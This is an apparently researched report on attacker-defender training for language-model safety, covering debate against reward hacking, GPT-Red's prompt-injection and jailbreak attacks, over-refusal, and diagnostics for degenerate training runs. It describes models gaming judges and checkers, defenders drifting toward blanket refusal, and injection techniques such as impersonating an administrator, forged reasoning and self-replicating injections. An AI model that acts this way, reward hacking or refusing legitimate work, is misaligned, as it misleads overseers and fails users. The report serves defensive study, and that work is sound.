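Google DeepMind tested a way to make the judge harder to fool. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) describes training on competition mathematics, where the right answers are known. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward. One model, Alice, proposes a solution, and a second, Bob, argues that it is wrong. The judge reads both and decides whether Alice was right, and that decision is the reward.

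Without Bob, in every set-up tested, the judge's reward kept rising while Alice's true accuracy rose briefly and then fell. With Bob, accuracy rose to a higher peak and stayed there. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the peak accuracy from training on the judge alone and the peak from training on the true answers. If those peaks were 60% and 80%, debate would reach about 69%.

The critic, Bob, also learned to exploit the judge. It pointed out real errors, but it also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge must reject the solution. When its output length was unlimited, accuracy collapsed during training, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton limited the length of its visible output. They acknowledge that the limit may also keep Bob from explaining subtle flaws.

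The opponent in debate attacks the answer itself, whereas the attacker in these attacker-defender systems works through the prompt. A critic of the defender's replies would have a reason to expose harm that the judge would miss, which an ordinary attacker has no incentive to reveal. The critic would also have a reason to make harmless replies sound dangerous. If the judge believed it, the defender would learn to refuse more, so the critic would need a penalty for false accusations on benign prompts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton tested only mathematics, and none of the attacker-defender systems here includes such a critic.

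### One model, four scores

Results depend on the judge and test set-up even when neither is being exploited. Four papers measured Qwen2.5 7B before and after Self-RedTeam training, and each cell in the table gives both rates. Lower is better for HarmBench's ready-made attacks and DAN's role-play prompts, and higher is better for XSTest.

| Paper | Scoring | HarmBench attacks | DAN prompts | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
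|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Malfa and colleagues | Ai2 Safety Toolkit | 23.4% → 15.6% | 61.3% → 42.3% | 91.2% → 88.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | WildGuard | 27.8% → 16.1% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Paulus and colleagues | GPT-4o | 31.6% → 16.8% | 36.3% → 36.3% | 82.4% → 82.8% |
| *MAGIC* | Qwen3Guard | 36.3% → 23.7% | 32.7% → 32.3% | 94.0% → 90.4% |

The untrained model's HarmBench rate varies by 12.9 points between papers, about as much as training changed it in any one paper. The trained defender is slightly less safe in *MAGIC*'s measurements than the untrained model is in La Malfa and colleagues'. The other three papers tested Liu and colleagues' Qwen defender rather than training their own, so the differences probably come mostly from the judges, prompt formats and software.

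All four found that Self-RedTeam training reduced harmful responses on HarmBench by between a third and a half. On DAN, two found a large improvement and two found essentially none, so support for the claim that this defender resists role-play attacks depends on who tested it.

The XSTest results are too close to settle whether training increased over-refusal. Of the 250 safe prompts, Liu and colleagues' trained model answered three more and Paulus and colleagues' answered one more, while La Malfa and colleagues' answered six fewer and *MAGIC*'s answered nine fewer. If each model's score is treated as an independent sample, chance alone would often produce a difference of two or three points.

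Comparing each defender with its own paper's baseline removes some of the variation. On HarmBench's ready-made attacks, AdvGame cut the attack success rate from 31.6% to 4.7% and MAGIC cut it from 36.3% to 5.5%, a fall of 85% in both cases. A ratio corrects for a judge that is consistently strict or lenient, but not for one that misses more harm after training than before. AdvGame's figure is the stronger evidence here because a Qwen model supplied its training rewards and GPT-4o scored the test, while MAGIC used Qwen3Guard for both.

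## GPT-Red: validity rules and many defenders at production scale

A judge that grades harm has to interpret text, and an attacker can exploit any misreading. Some attacks have outcomes that are easier to verify, such as whether a model revealed a password or sent a file to a stranger. OpenAI focused on these attacks when it trained GPT-Red, an attacker model it uses only internally.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, and OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI mixed in ordinary training tasks to preserve the attacker's general skills, much as Liu and colleagues used imitation data to protect their defender's answers.

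### Prompt injection

In a *direct* prompt injection, a user's message tries to override the developer's rules for the model. In an *indirect* injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else.

OpenAI built indirect attacks from agent tasks in its normal training. When the defender uses a tool, the training system pauses the task and lets the attacker edit one designated part of the tool's output, such as the body of an email. The attacker can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version.

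Testing drafts also eases the problem that MAGIC's attacker faces when every attack in a group fails. If only 2% of drafts work, an attacker that submits its first draft almost always earns no reward, but one that tests 50 drafts has a 64% chance of finding one that works.

### What counts as a win for the attacker

An injection earns reward only if it reaches its goal and stays within the *threat model*, the rules about which text the attacker controls. An invalid attack earns zero. Without this rule, the attacker could rewrite the user's request to ask that the file be sent to a stranger, and the defender would lose reward for following its user's instructions.

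A fixed penalty would be weaker than the zero rule. If valid attacks succeed 4% of the time and rule-breaking ones always succeed, a penalty of 0.5 still gives the rule-breaking attack a reward of 0.5, compared with an average of 0.04 for the valid one. Under the zero rule, only the valid attack gets any reward. CHASE's product works the same way, except that its intent score can take values between 0 and 1.

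Programs score many of the direct injections, checking, for example, whether the defender revealed a secret PIN or kept to a required format. The attackers found false wins here too. In one case, the developer's rules banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checker counted as a violation. In another, the attacker requested a structure nested so deeply that the defender was likely to lose count of the brackets and break a rule requiring valid output.

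The second trick resembles the confusion attacks that Paulus and colleagues predicted for zero-sum games. On direct injections, OpenAI often rewarded the attacker and defender symmetrically, and for some goals any rule violation counted as a success. Indirect injections have a specific goal, such as stealing a credential, so an attack that only confuses the agent earns no reward.

OpenAI kept a collection of attacks that exploit ambiguous rules as one of its tests of GPT-5.6. A high score may partly mean that the model learned the checker's interpretation of a rule, which doesn't help a user who wants an answer in Chinese. An August update to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes revised tasks with clearer grading that is harder to exploit.

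### Grading jailbreaks against the worst answer

GPT-Red also trained on jailbreaks, though less than on prompt injection. A rubric for each jailbreak scores how close the defender's reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe partial answer.

This discourages semantic drift without a separate intent score. If the goal is to steal a password and the attacker asks for a film villain's speech about passwords, the score stays near zero even if the defender fully complies, because the speech is very different from the worst possible answer. The graded scale also gives partial credit, as in *Learning to Attack and Defend*.

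Two filters remove other false wins. The first rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation. Such attacks could fool the judges in CHASE and SEMA.

The second filter rejects attacks that do not resemble a plausible user conversation. Other systems use a KL penalty for this purpose, but here passing the filter is a condition for reward, so a large gain elsewhere cannot make up for failing it. The drawback, as with AdvGame, is that the defender gets no practice against nonsense strings.

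One published jailbreak rewrites a request about a chemical weapon as a novelist's question about making perfume. OpenAI withheld the model's reply because it contains harmful text, so readers cannot tell how much of the requested information it contains.

The jailbreak score has no term for usefulness, so the rest of the defender's training has to supply the incentive to help.

### Finishing the task

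Prompt injection allows a better rule because the user's request is usually innocent. The defender must complete that request and ignore the injected instructions. The table compares this rule with one that rewards only resistance.

| Defender's behaviour | Reward for resisting only | Reward for resisting and finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task and ignores the injection | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses to continue | 1 | 0 |
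| Ignores everything the tool returns | 1 | 0 if the task needs that material |
| Does the task and obeys the injection | 0 | 0 |

Blanket refusal is one of the best policies under the first rule, but the second makes it one of the worst. A non-answer also fails, since writing about calendars does not complete a task to book a meeting. Self-RedTeam needs separate benign prompts to penalize refusal, whereas here every attacked task tests both safety and usefulness. The tasks come from ordinary training, so they already have a way to score success.

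The reward has to require both resisting the injection and completing the task. Suppose a defender that continues with a hard task falls for the injection 40% of the time and finishes the task 30% of the time. If these events are independent, continuing earns an average of 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, and refusing earns 0. If the reward were instead the average of the two scores, continuing would earn 0.45 and refusing would earn 0.5, so the defender would learn to give up on hard tasks.

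The rule is less effective when the developer's only instruction is a prohibition, because a model told never to reveal a PIN can comply by refusing to respond at all.

It may also miss a subtler kind of over-refusal, in which an agent ignores legitimate instructions in a tool's output. Agents often should follow instructions they find in files, such as the setup steps for a software project. In one of OpenAI's examples, a fake notice told a coding agent that the project's check script lacked a required step, and GPT-5.6 ran its checks another way. Real projects contain legitimate notices like this. If nearly every instruction in a tool's output were hostile during training, the defender could learn to ignore them all and lose reward only on tasks that depended on following one. XSTest and similar sets of chat prompts would not detect this.

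### Why one defender was not enough

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, an attacker that faced a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each defender's particular weakness.

A varied population of defenders does not automatically produce varied attacks. In the table, which uses invented numbers, a general attack works 60% of the time on every defender, while a specialised attack works 90% of the time on one defender and 10% on the others.

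| Attacker's strategy | Success against one defender | Average success against nine defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the general attack | 60% | 60% |
| Always use the same specialised attack | 90% | 19% |
| Test the defender, then choose an attack | 90% | 90% |

With one defender, the attacker can keep repeating a single specialised attack. With nine defenders that it cannot tell apart, it does best by repeating the attack that works best on average, so it still uses only one. Varying its attacks helps only if it can test the defender first, as GPT-Red can, and if no single attack works well on all nine. If one attack worked 95% of the time on every defender, the attacker would gain little from testing them.

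OpenAI illustrated this by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders. It then replayed attacks that had beaten one defender against the other eight, and some failed. OpenAI concludes that the attacker had learned to inspect its opponents and tailor its attacks, but some failures could also mean that the other defenders were stronger. The replay only tests whether attacks transfer between defenders, so the attacker might still have used just one trick against each defender. OpenAI's researchers found that the finished model's attacks varied even within a single scenario, but they judged this by reading the attacks.

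According to *GPT-Red*, OpenAI finished training the attacker and then used it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 was therefore not part of this game and learned from an attacker that was no longer adapting. Liu and colleagues' defender overfitted under the same arrangement. Varied attacks should reduce the risk of overfitting, but only tests on unfamiliar attacks can show whether they did.

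### How strong the attacker became

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on its own copy of a public competition in indirect prompt injection. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. Some of this advantage comes from searching for attacks by testing them on the defender. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without such testing and much better with it. OpenAI cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

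The most convincing demonstration was an attack on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the live agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. These results are observable, so an over-generous judge cannot explain them.

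### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on several kinds of attack that it had kept out of training. In one test, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out some datasets and all agentic coding tasks.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| New direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
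| New indirect injections by GPT-Red | 3.77% of attempts succeeded |
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks | The model resisted more than 50% in each test, and up to 89% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | None succeeded, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |

The first two figures are for Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. The held-out tests are the hardest because OpenAI selected many of the attacks for having worked before. OpenAI also notes that errors in labels and rewards prevent any model from getting a perfect score on some tests.

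The 3.77% is not comparable with the 84% success rate against GPT-5.1, because the 3.77% is a share of individual attempts and the 84% is the share of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% success rate would succeed at least once in 20 tries 54% of the time. The real figure could be much lower if the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios.

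The smaller models did slightly better than Sol on indirect injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives attack success rates of 3.32% for the mid-sized Terra and 2.94% for the smallest, Luna. These gaps may be noise, or the smaller models may sometimes fail to carry out complicated injected instructions. In an older test of injections in search results and function calls, Luna did slightly worse than Sol.

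Scores on the older tests rose over several releases. The table shows the share of attacks that each model resisted, from OpenAI's system card.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections through connected services such as email | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Injections through search and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% |

The table cannot isolate the effect of attacker-defender training, because earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed attacks to several of these models and each release also changed in many other ways. OpenAI's smaller controlled experiments are better evidence. In these, defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than defenders trained against a frozen one.

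The jailbreak results are a rough check on whether general improvements in the model explain the gains on prompt injection. If they did, jailbreak resistance should probably have risen too. But GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 in a test with attackers that adapt over several messages, and GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks.

### Over-refusal and capability

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on general capabilities and on tasks designed to detect over-refusal, and *GPT-Red* reports that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected". The text gives no scores for either kind of test.

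The reward makes this claim plausible, since a defender that abandons its tasks earns nothing on injections. But the numbers matter, because Self-RedTeam's Llama model did well on XSTest while refusing about half of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. An equivalent test for an agent would use tasks in which it should follow an instruction in a file or an email, and compare its behavior before and after adversarial training.

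OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a model trained with a scaled-up version of the same approach. Resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, cutting the success rate of attacks by a factor of about 18. In OpenAI's comparison, Astra also handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and was more helpful on legitimate ones. Astra's training differed in many other ways, so this result does not establish how adversarial training affected GPT-5.6.

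OpenAI used a stronger check on overfitting for Astra's jailbreak tests, taking half of the prompts in each fixed set from an attacker that had supplied no training data. However, all the prompts were written to break earlier GPT models, so those models' lower scores partly reflect how OpenAI chose the prompts.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals cannot use it, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from rerunning the main tests. OpenAI chose the scenarios, trained the attacker and graded the results. It describes the computing budget only by comparison with its other training runs.

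Tests of the public models would measure something slightly different from OpenAI's robustness tests, which excluded production safeguards such as classifiers that block unsafe output. An outside tester may be unable to tell whether the model resisted an attack or a safeguard stopped it. The same problem affects tests of over-refusal.

In August, TechRepublic concluded that independent testing was still needed to see how well the gains transfer to other applications. OpenAI also ran evaluations for Astra with Gray Swan, which builds automated red-teaming tools.

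GPT-Red's reward is also limited to the goals its designers think to set. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed *self-replicating* injections, which make an agent copy the hostile instructions into its own emails or files, where other agents may read them. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) explains that OpenAI found them in June by giving GPT-Red-style attackers the additional goal of making the target repeat the injection in its output. The affected models included GPT-5.5 and a smaller version of GPT-5.4.

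*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. OpenAI has since made self-replication one of the attacker's training goals. Before that change, the attacker earned no extra reward for an injection that spread, so a low attack success rate would have provided little information about this threat.

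## Telling a healthy run from a degenerate one

A low attack success rate did not alert OpenAI to self-replicating injections, because the attacker had no incentive to look for them. A rate that falls during training may mean that the defender has become robust, but it may also mean that the defender is refusing everything, the attacker has stopped writing real attacks, or the judge has started to miss harm. One or two extra measurements can usually distinguish these cases.

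### Four causes of a falling rate

The table uses invented numbers for four runs that look the same in the training log.

| What happened | Attack success rate in training | Fresh benign prompts answered | Same attacker against the starting defender | Attack success rate by a second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender became robust | 2% | 95% | 60% | 3% |
| Defender refuses everything | 2% | 4% | 60% | 2% |
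| Attacker collapsed | 2% | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Judge misses harm | 2% | 95% | 60% | 25% |

If the attacker collapses, the defender's robustness is unknown, so developers also need to test the defender against older attackers or a fixed set of attacks.

*MAGIC* includes the data for most of these checks. Its trained attacker and an untrained one each rewrote 600 harmful requests once, and GPT-4o judged the replies from five defenders.

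| Defender | Untrained attacker | MAGIC's attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 31.3% |
| MAGIC's defender | 10.5% | 9.0% |

The trained attacker beat the untrained one on all four outside models, so it had not collapsed. Its 9.0% success rate against MAGIC's defender therefore reflects a change in the defender. That defender still answered 96.8% of benign WildJailbreak prompts, so it was not refusing everything. GPT-4o had not supplied the training rewards.

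Tests of the defender alone can miss a failing attacker. In the Llama run whose attacker began refusing to write attacks, the defender gave fewer harmful responses than in the comparison run. It answered 80.8% of benign WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 84.4% in the other run. Neither result looks alarming. Liu and colleagues saw the refusals in fewer than 10% of checkpoints, so a developer who inspected a single run could easily miss them. Counting the attacker's refusals would have revealed the problem directly.

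### Training curves that favour the worse model

Liu and colleagues plot both players' results during training, averaged over three runs. Under self-play, the defender starts badly and improves steadily while the attacker's success declines. The defender trained alone on fixed attacks overfitted, yet it looks better on these curves because it becomes harmless much sooner and earns the refusal reward more often. A defender's training score depends on how hard its prompts are, so scores from runs with different opponents are not comparable.

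The attacker trained alone also looks impressive if one plots only its success rate, which stays high throughout. The warning sign is the share of faithful rewrites, which falls to about 60%.

AdvGame shows the same problem with judges. Paulus and colleagues tracked validation reward on 256 harmful and 256 benign prompts in jailbreak form. Both players earned more in the run where a judge scored each response alone than in the run where a judge compared two responses. But the two runs used different judges to produce the rewards, so their curves were on different scales. When GPT-4o judged both runs, the ranking reversed, on HarmBench as well as in the tests below.

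| Test | Pairwise judge | Single scores |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | 8.5% | 30.8% |
| DAN prompts that succeeded | 10.3% | 20.7% |
| Arena-Hard score (higher is better) | 61.3 | 56.3 |

The sum of the two players' rewards is another check. In AdvGame, a clear answer scores well for one player and badly for the other, so both rewards should rise together only if gibberish becomes rarer, more replies partly satisfy both standards, or the judge's scoring becomes more lenient. Reading a few dozen replies should show which of these happened.

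Reward curves are more useful when the judge stays the same. When Paulus and colleagues trained without averaging model weights, the reward curves were lower and the safety test results were worse too.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* describes controlled experiments on direct prompt injection in which the attacker's success rate rises, dips and rises again. OpenAI interprets each dip as the defender learning to resist one kind of attack, after which the attacker finds another. The attacker made simple attempts to override the system's instructions early on, and later forged reasoning that the defender mistook for its own.

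The same curve could come from a less healthy process, in which the defender forgets old defences as it learns new ones and the attacker rotates through the same few tricks. Robustness on held-out injections is better evidence, because it rose almost steadily over the same kind of training, and it should have fallen if the defender kept forgetting. But a model can pass some direct-injection tests by refusing to respond, so the robustness curve would be more convincing alongside a curve for completed tasks.

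### Old checkpoints against new ones

Training logs record only how the current attacker does against the current defender. If both improve at the same speed, the attacker's success rate does not change. Developers can see the progress by saving copies of both models during training and testing every saved attacker against every saved defender.

| | Defender at step 0 | Defender at step 100 | Defender at step 200 |
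|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker at step 0 | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Attacker at step 100 | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Attacker at step 200 | 65% | 50% | 30% |

The logged success rate would stay at 30% throughout. But the success rate rises down each column, so the attacker is improving, and it falls along each row, so the defender is too. If the defender forgot its early lessons, the top row might instead be 30%, 5% and 40%.

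*MAGIC* presents such a grid as a heatmap, using 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. It uses the heatmap instead of the usual plots of how widely attacks are scattered, arguing that varied attacks are not necessarily effective. The paper reports that the attacker improved early in training, the defender adapted quickly, and the attacker then had more difficulty finding better attacks. It concludes that the game reached an equilibrium.

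The heatmap is evidence that play settled down, but not that it reached an equilibrium. An attacker trained with GRPO also stops improving when nearly all its attacks fail and its sample groups provide no training signal. A stronger test would freeze the final defender and train a new attacker against it, starting with easier opponents if necessary. Game theorists call the most an attacker could gain this way the defender's *exploitability*. At an equilibrium, the new attacker would do no better than the old one.

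The heatmap also uses only harmful requests. A defender drifting toward blanket refusal would produce the same falling attack success rates, so a second heatmap is needed to show refusals of benign seeds.

*GPT-Red* includes a similar grid for an early self-play experiment. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender, so the attacker had not lost old skills while learning new ones. Attackers trained against a fixed model did well against that model but worse against others, and were more likely to repeat one strategy. OpenAI also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's main training run against older models, where they succeeded up to nearly twice as often.

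An attacker that exploits the grader could produce the same pattern. One of OpenAI's checkers wrongly counted a reply in Chinese as a violation, and with a checker like that, asking for a reply in Chinese might work against every saved defender. Someone should therefore read a sample of the winning attacks, especially those that beat all defenders equally.

A full grid of ten attacker and ten defender checkpoints has 100 pairings, or 32,000 attacks at 320 requests per pairing. Testing only the newest attacker against every defender and the newest defender against every attacker takes 19 pairings and still reveals forgetting by the newest models.

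### Signals from each player

Benign test prompts should come from outside the training game and include both plain questions that sound dangerous and harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. MAGIC's defender trained on plain prompts answered nearly all of the dangerous-sounding questions but half of the jailbreak-like prompts. Paulus and colleagues report a gap between training and validation compliance, which they connect to the Llama defender's refusals of jailbreak-like benign prompts. They attribute this to a Llama attacker too weak to write convincing prompts of this kind, and suggest adding ready-made ones to the training data. A widening gap therefore suggests that the game's benign prompts have become too easy for the defender.

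Comparing the defender's answers with those of the starting model would detect non-answers, which refusal counts miss. Average answer length takes little compute to track and gives an early warning.

Rewrite faithfulness is more informative when measured separately for harmful and benign seeds. A 60% average could mean that the attacker rewrites every harmful seed faithfully but only 20% of benign ones, or that it strays equally often from both. The payoffs in Self-RedTeam predict the first pattern, while the second suggests a general failure to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues report only the combined share.

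Diversity also depended on the seed for the attacker trained alone. It used the equivalent of about 3.3 equally common tactics on benign seeds, compared with 1.9 across all seeds, so most of its collapse was on harmful seeds. The self-play attacker's diversity barely depended on the seed. Low attack diversity does not necessarily mean the defender is weak. Self-play without hidden reasoning produced the least varied attacks, but its Llama defender gave harmful responses to only 2.4% of WildJailbreak's attacks and refused nearly half of the benign prompts.

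Developers training with GRPO can log the share of groups in which every sample earned the same reward. They should count groups where every sample failed separately from groups where every sample succeeded, because an attacker that never wins and one that always wins need opposite remedies. For the defender, the most important count is benign prompts on which every response was a refusal, since those groups give it no signal to stop refusing.

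KL divergence from the reference model should rise sharply if either player starts writing gibberish. It is a poor way to detect blanket refusal, which can add less than 5 nats per prompt. Logging it separately for benign prompts would help, because a large rise on harmful prompts may only mean the defender has learned to refuse them. MAGIC gives the KL penalty zero weight in training, but its developers could still measure the divergence.

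### What higher perplexity means

If a model gives the T tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_T, the text's perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T)

When Liu and colleagues added imitation data to self-play, the perplexity of the attacks rose from 20.00 to 24.74. The starting model's own attacks had a perplexity of 8.62 according to the detailed results, though the main text attributes that figure to the attacker trained alone. Liu and colleagues interpret the rise as strong evidence of new attack strategies.

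The rise in perplexity from 8.62 to 24.74 means that each token is about 2.9 times less probable on average. Over a 50-token prompt, this lowers the log-probability by 53 nats, more than the 40-nat gap assumed earlier for a gibberish prompt. An inventive prompt and a garbled one can therefore have the same perplexity.

The starting perplexity is also unusually low because the model was scoring its own writing. Almost any other author's prompts would score higher, even ordinary ones written by a person. The imitation data is another reason to doubt that higher perplexity means more inventive attacks. It consists of the starting model's answers to harmless prompts, so there is no obvious reason it would make attacks more inventive, yet its use coincided with higher perplexity and slightly less varied attacks.

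The other evidence is mixed. The attacks printed in the paper are readable English, which suggests that the attacker was not producing gibberish. Self-play attacks used a broader mix of tactics, but the analysis assigned every attack to one of 35 known tactics, so it could not have detected a new one.

Several comparisons would settle the matter:

- Human-written jailbreaks and scrambled versions of the attacks, scored by the same model, would show what perplexity to expect from fluent text and from nonsense.
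- Token-by-token scores would show whether the improbability is spread through the prompt or concentrated in a few strange fragments.
- The attacker's perplexity on its own output would separate randomness from repetition. If an attack scores 24.74 under the starting model but only 3 under the attacker, the attacker has probably memorised an unusual template. If it scores 20 under the attacker, the text has become more random.
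- Faithful attacks that succeed according to a second judge, and that readers cannot match to a known tactic, would be direct evidence of novelty.

### Agreement with a second judge

A judge not used in training can score a sample of replies at each checkpoint. Developers should compare its verdict on each reply with the training judge's verdict and watch whether agreement falls as training continues. Comparing overall flag rates is not enough, because two judges that each flag 25% of replies could flag entirely different ones and agree on only half of all replies.

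In *MAGIC*, GPT-4o and Qwen3Guard gave similar rates for the untrained Qwen model but different rates for the trained defender, so comparing them only before training would have missed the disagreement.

The scores also contain information that the success rate discards. GPT-4o's average score for the untrained model was 2.44 out of 5, although only about a quarter of the replies scored the 5 needed to count as a success, so the others averaged about 1.6. A defender that turned every 5 into a 4 would have an attack success rate of zero while still giving substantial help, so the average score is worth plotting separately.

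### From signal to likely cause

No row in this table is conclusive without the check in its last column.

| Signal during training | Likely cause | Check that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success falls and benign refusals rise | Defender moving toward blanket refusal | Both plain and jailbreak-like benign prompts |
| Attack success falls against old defenders too | Attacker collapsed or forgot its skills | Count attacker refusals and read its attacks |
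| Attack success rises while faithfulness falls | Semantic drift | Faithfulness split by harmful and benign seeds |
| Benign prompts answered, but answers get shorter or worse | Non-answers, or a change in format | Pairwise comparison with the starting model's answers |
| One tactic dominates | Attacker overfitted to one defender | Replay its attacks against other defenders |
| Nearly all attack groups fail | Attacker too weak, or defender very robust | A new attacker trained against easier opponents first |
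| KL divergence and perplexity jump | Gibberish, or an unusual but fluent style | Token-by-token scores and a sample of the text |
| Training reward rises while a second judge's score falls | Exploitation of the training judge | Human labels where the judges disagree |
| Success rate stays flat | Both players improving, or neither | Old checkpoints against new ones |

### Stopping rules and alarms

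The published stopping rules are mostly fixed budgets. Liu and colleagues and *MAGIC* both plan 300 training steps and stop at 200. Paulus and colleagues stop after 48 hours or 1,000 steps, whichever comes first. Neither these papers nor *GPT-Red* describes a rule for halting a run when refusals, drift or judge disagreement pass a set level.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* comes closer to distinguishing healthy runs from degenerate ones, because it saves the defender when the attacker's reward stops rising. That rule depends on how the game is going, but the attacker's reward also levels off when the attacker is stuck. Testing the saved attacker against older defenders would help show whether its reward stopped rising because the defender had become robust.

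An alarm for blanket refusal would be easy to add, but each check needs enough prompts to keep false alarms rare. Suppose a developer halts training when compliance on fresh benign prompts falls from 95% to 90%. If the defender had not changed, chance alone would trigger the alarm in about 10% of checks with 50 prompts and about 0.1% of checks with 250.

Checks also have to be frequent. One of the collapsed runs in Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play looked normal at step 50 and was useless by step 100. In alternating training, each role swap is a natural time to check, and MAGIC's players swap every 15 steps. Simultaneous training has no swaps, so developers would have to choose an interval. Developers who use the same benign prompts to tune the reward and to trigger the alarm will gradually fit the system to those prompts, so they should keep a separate set for the final evaluation.
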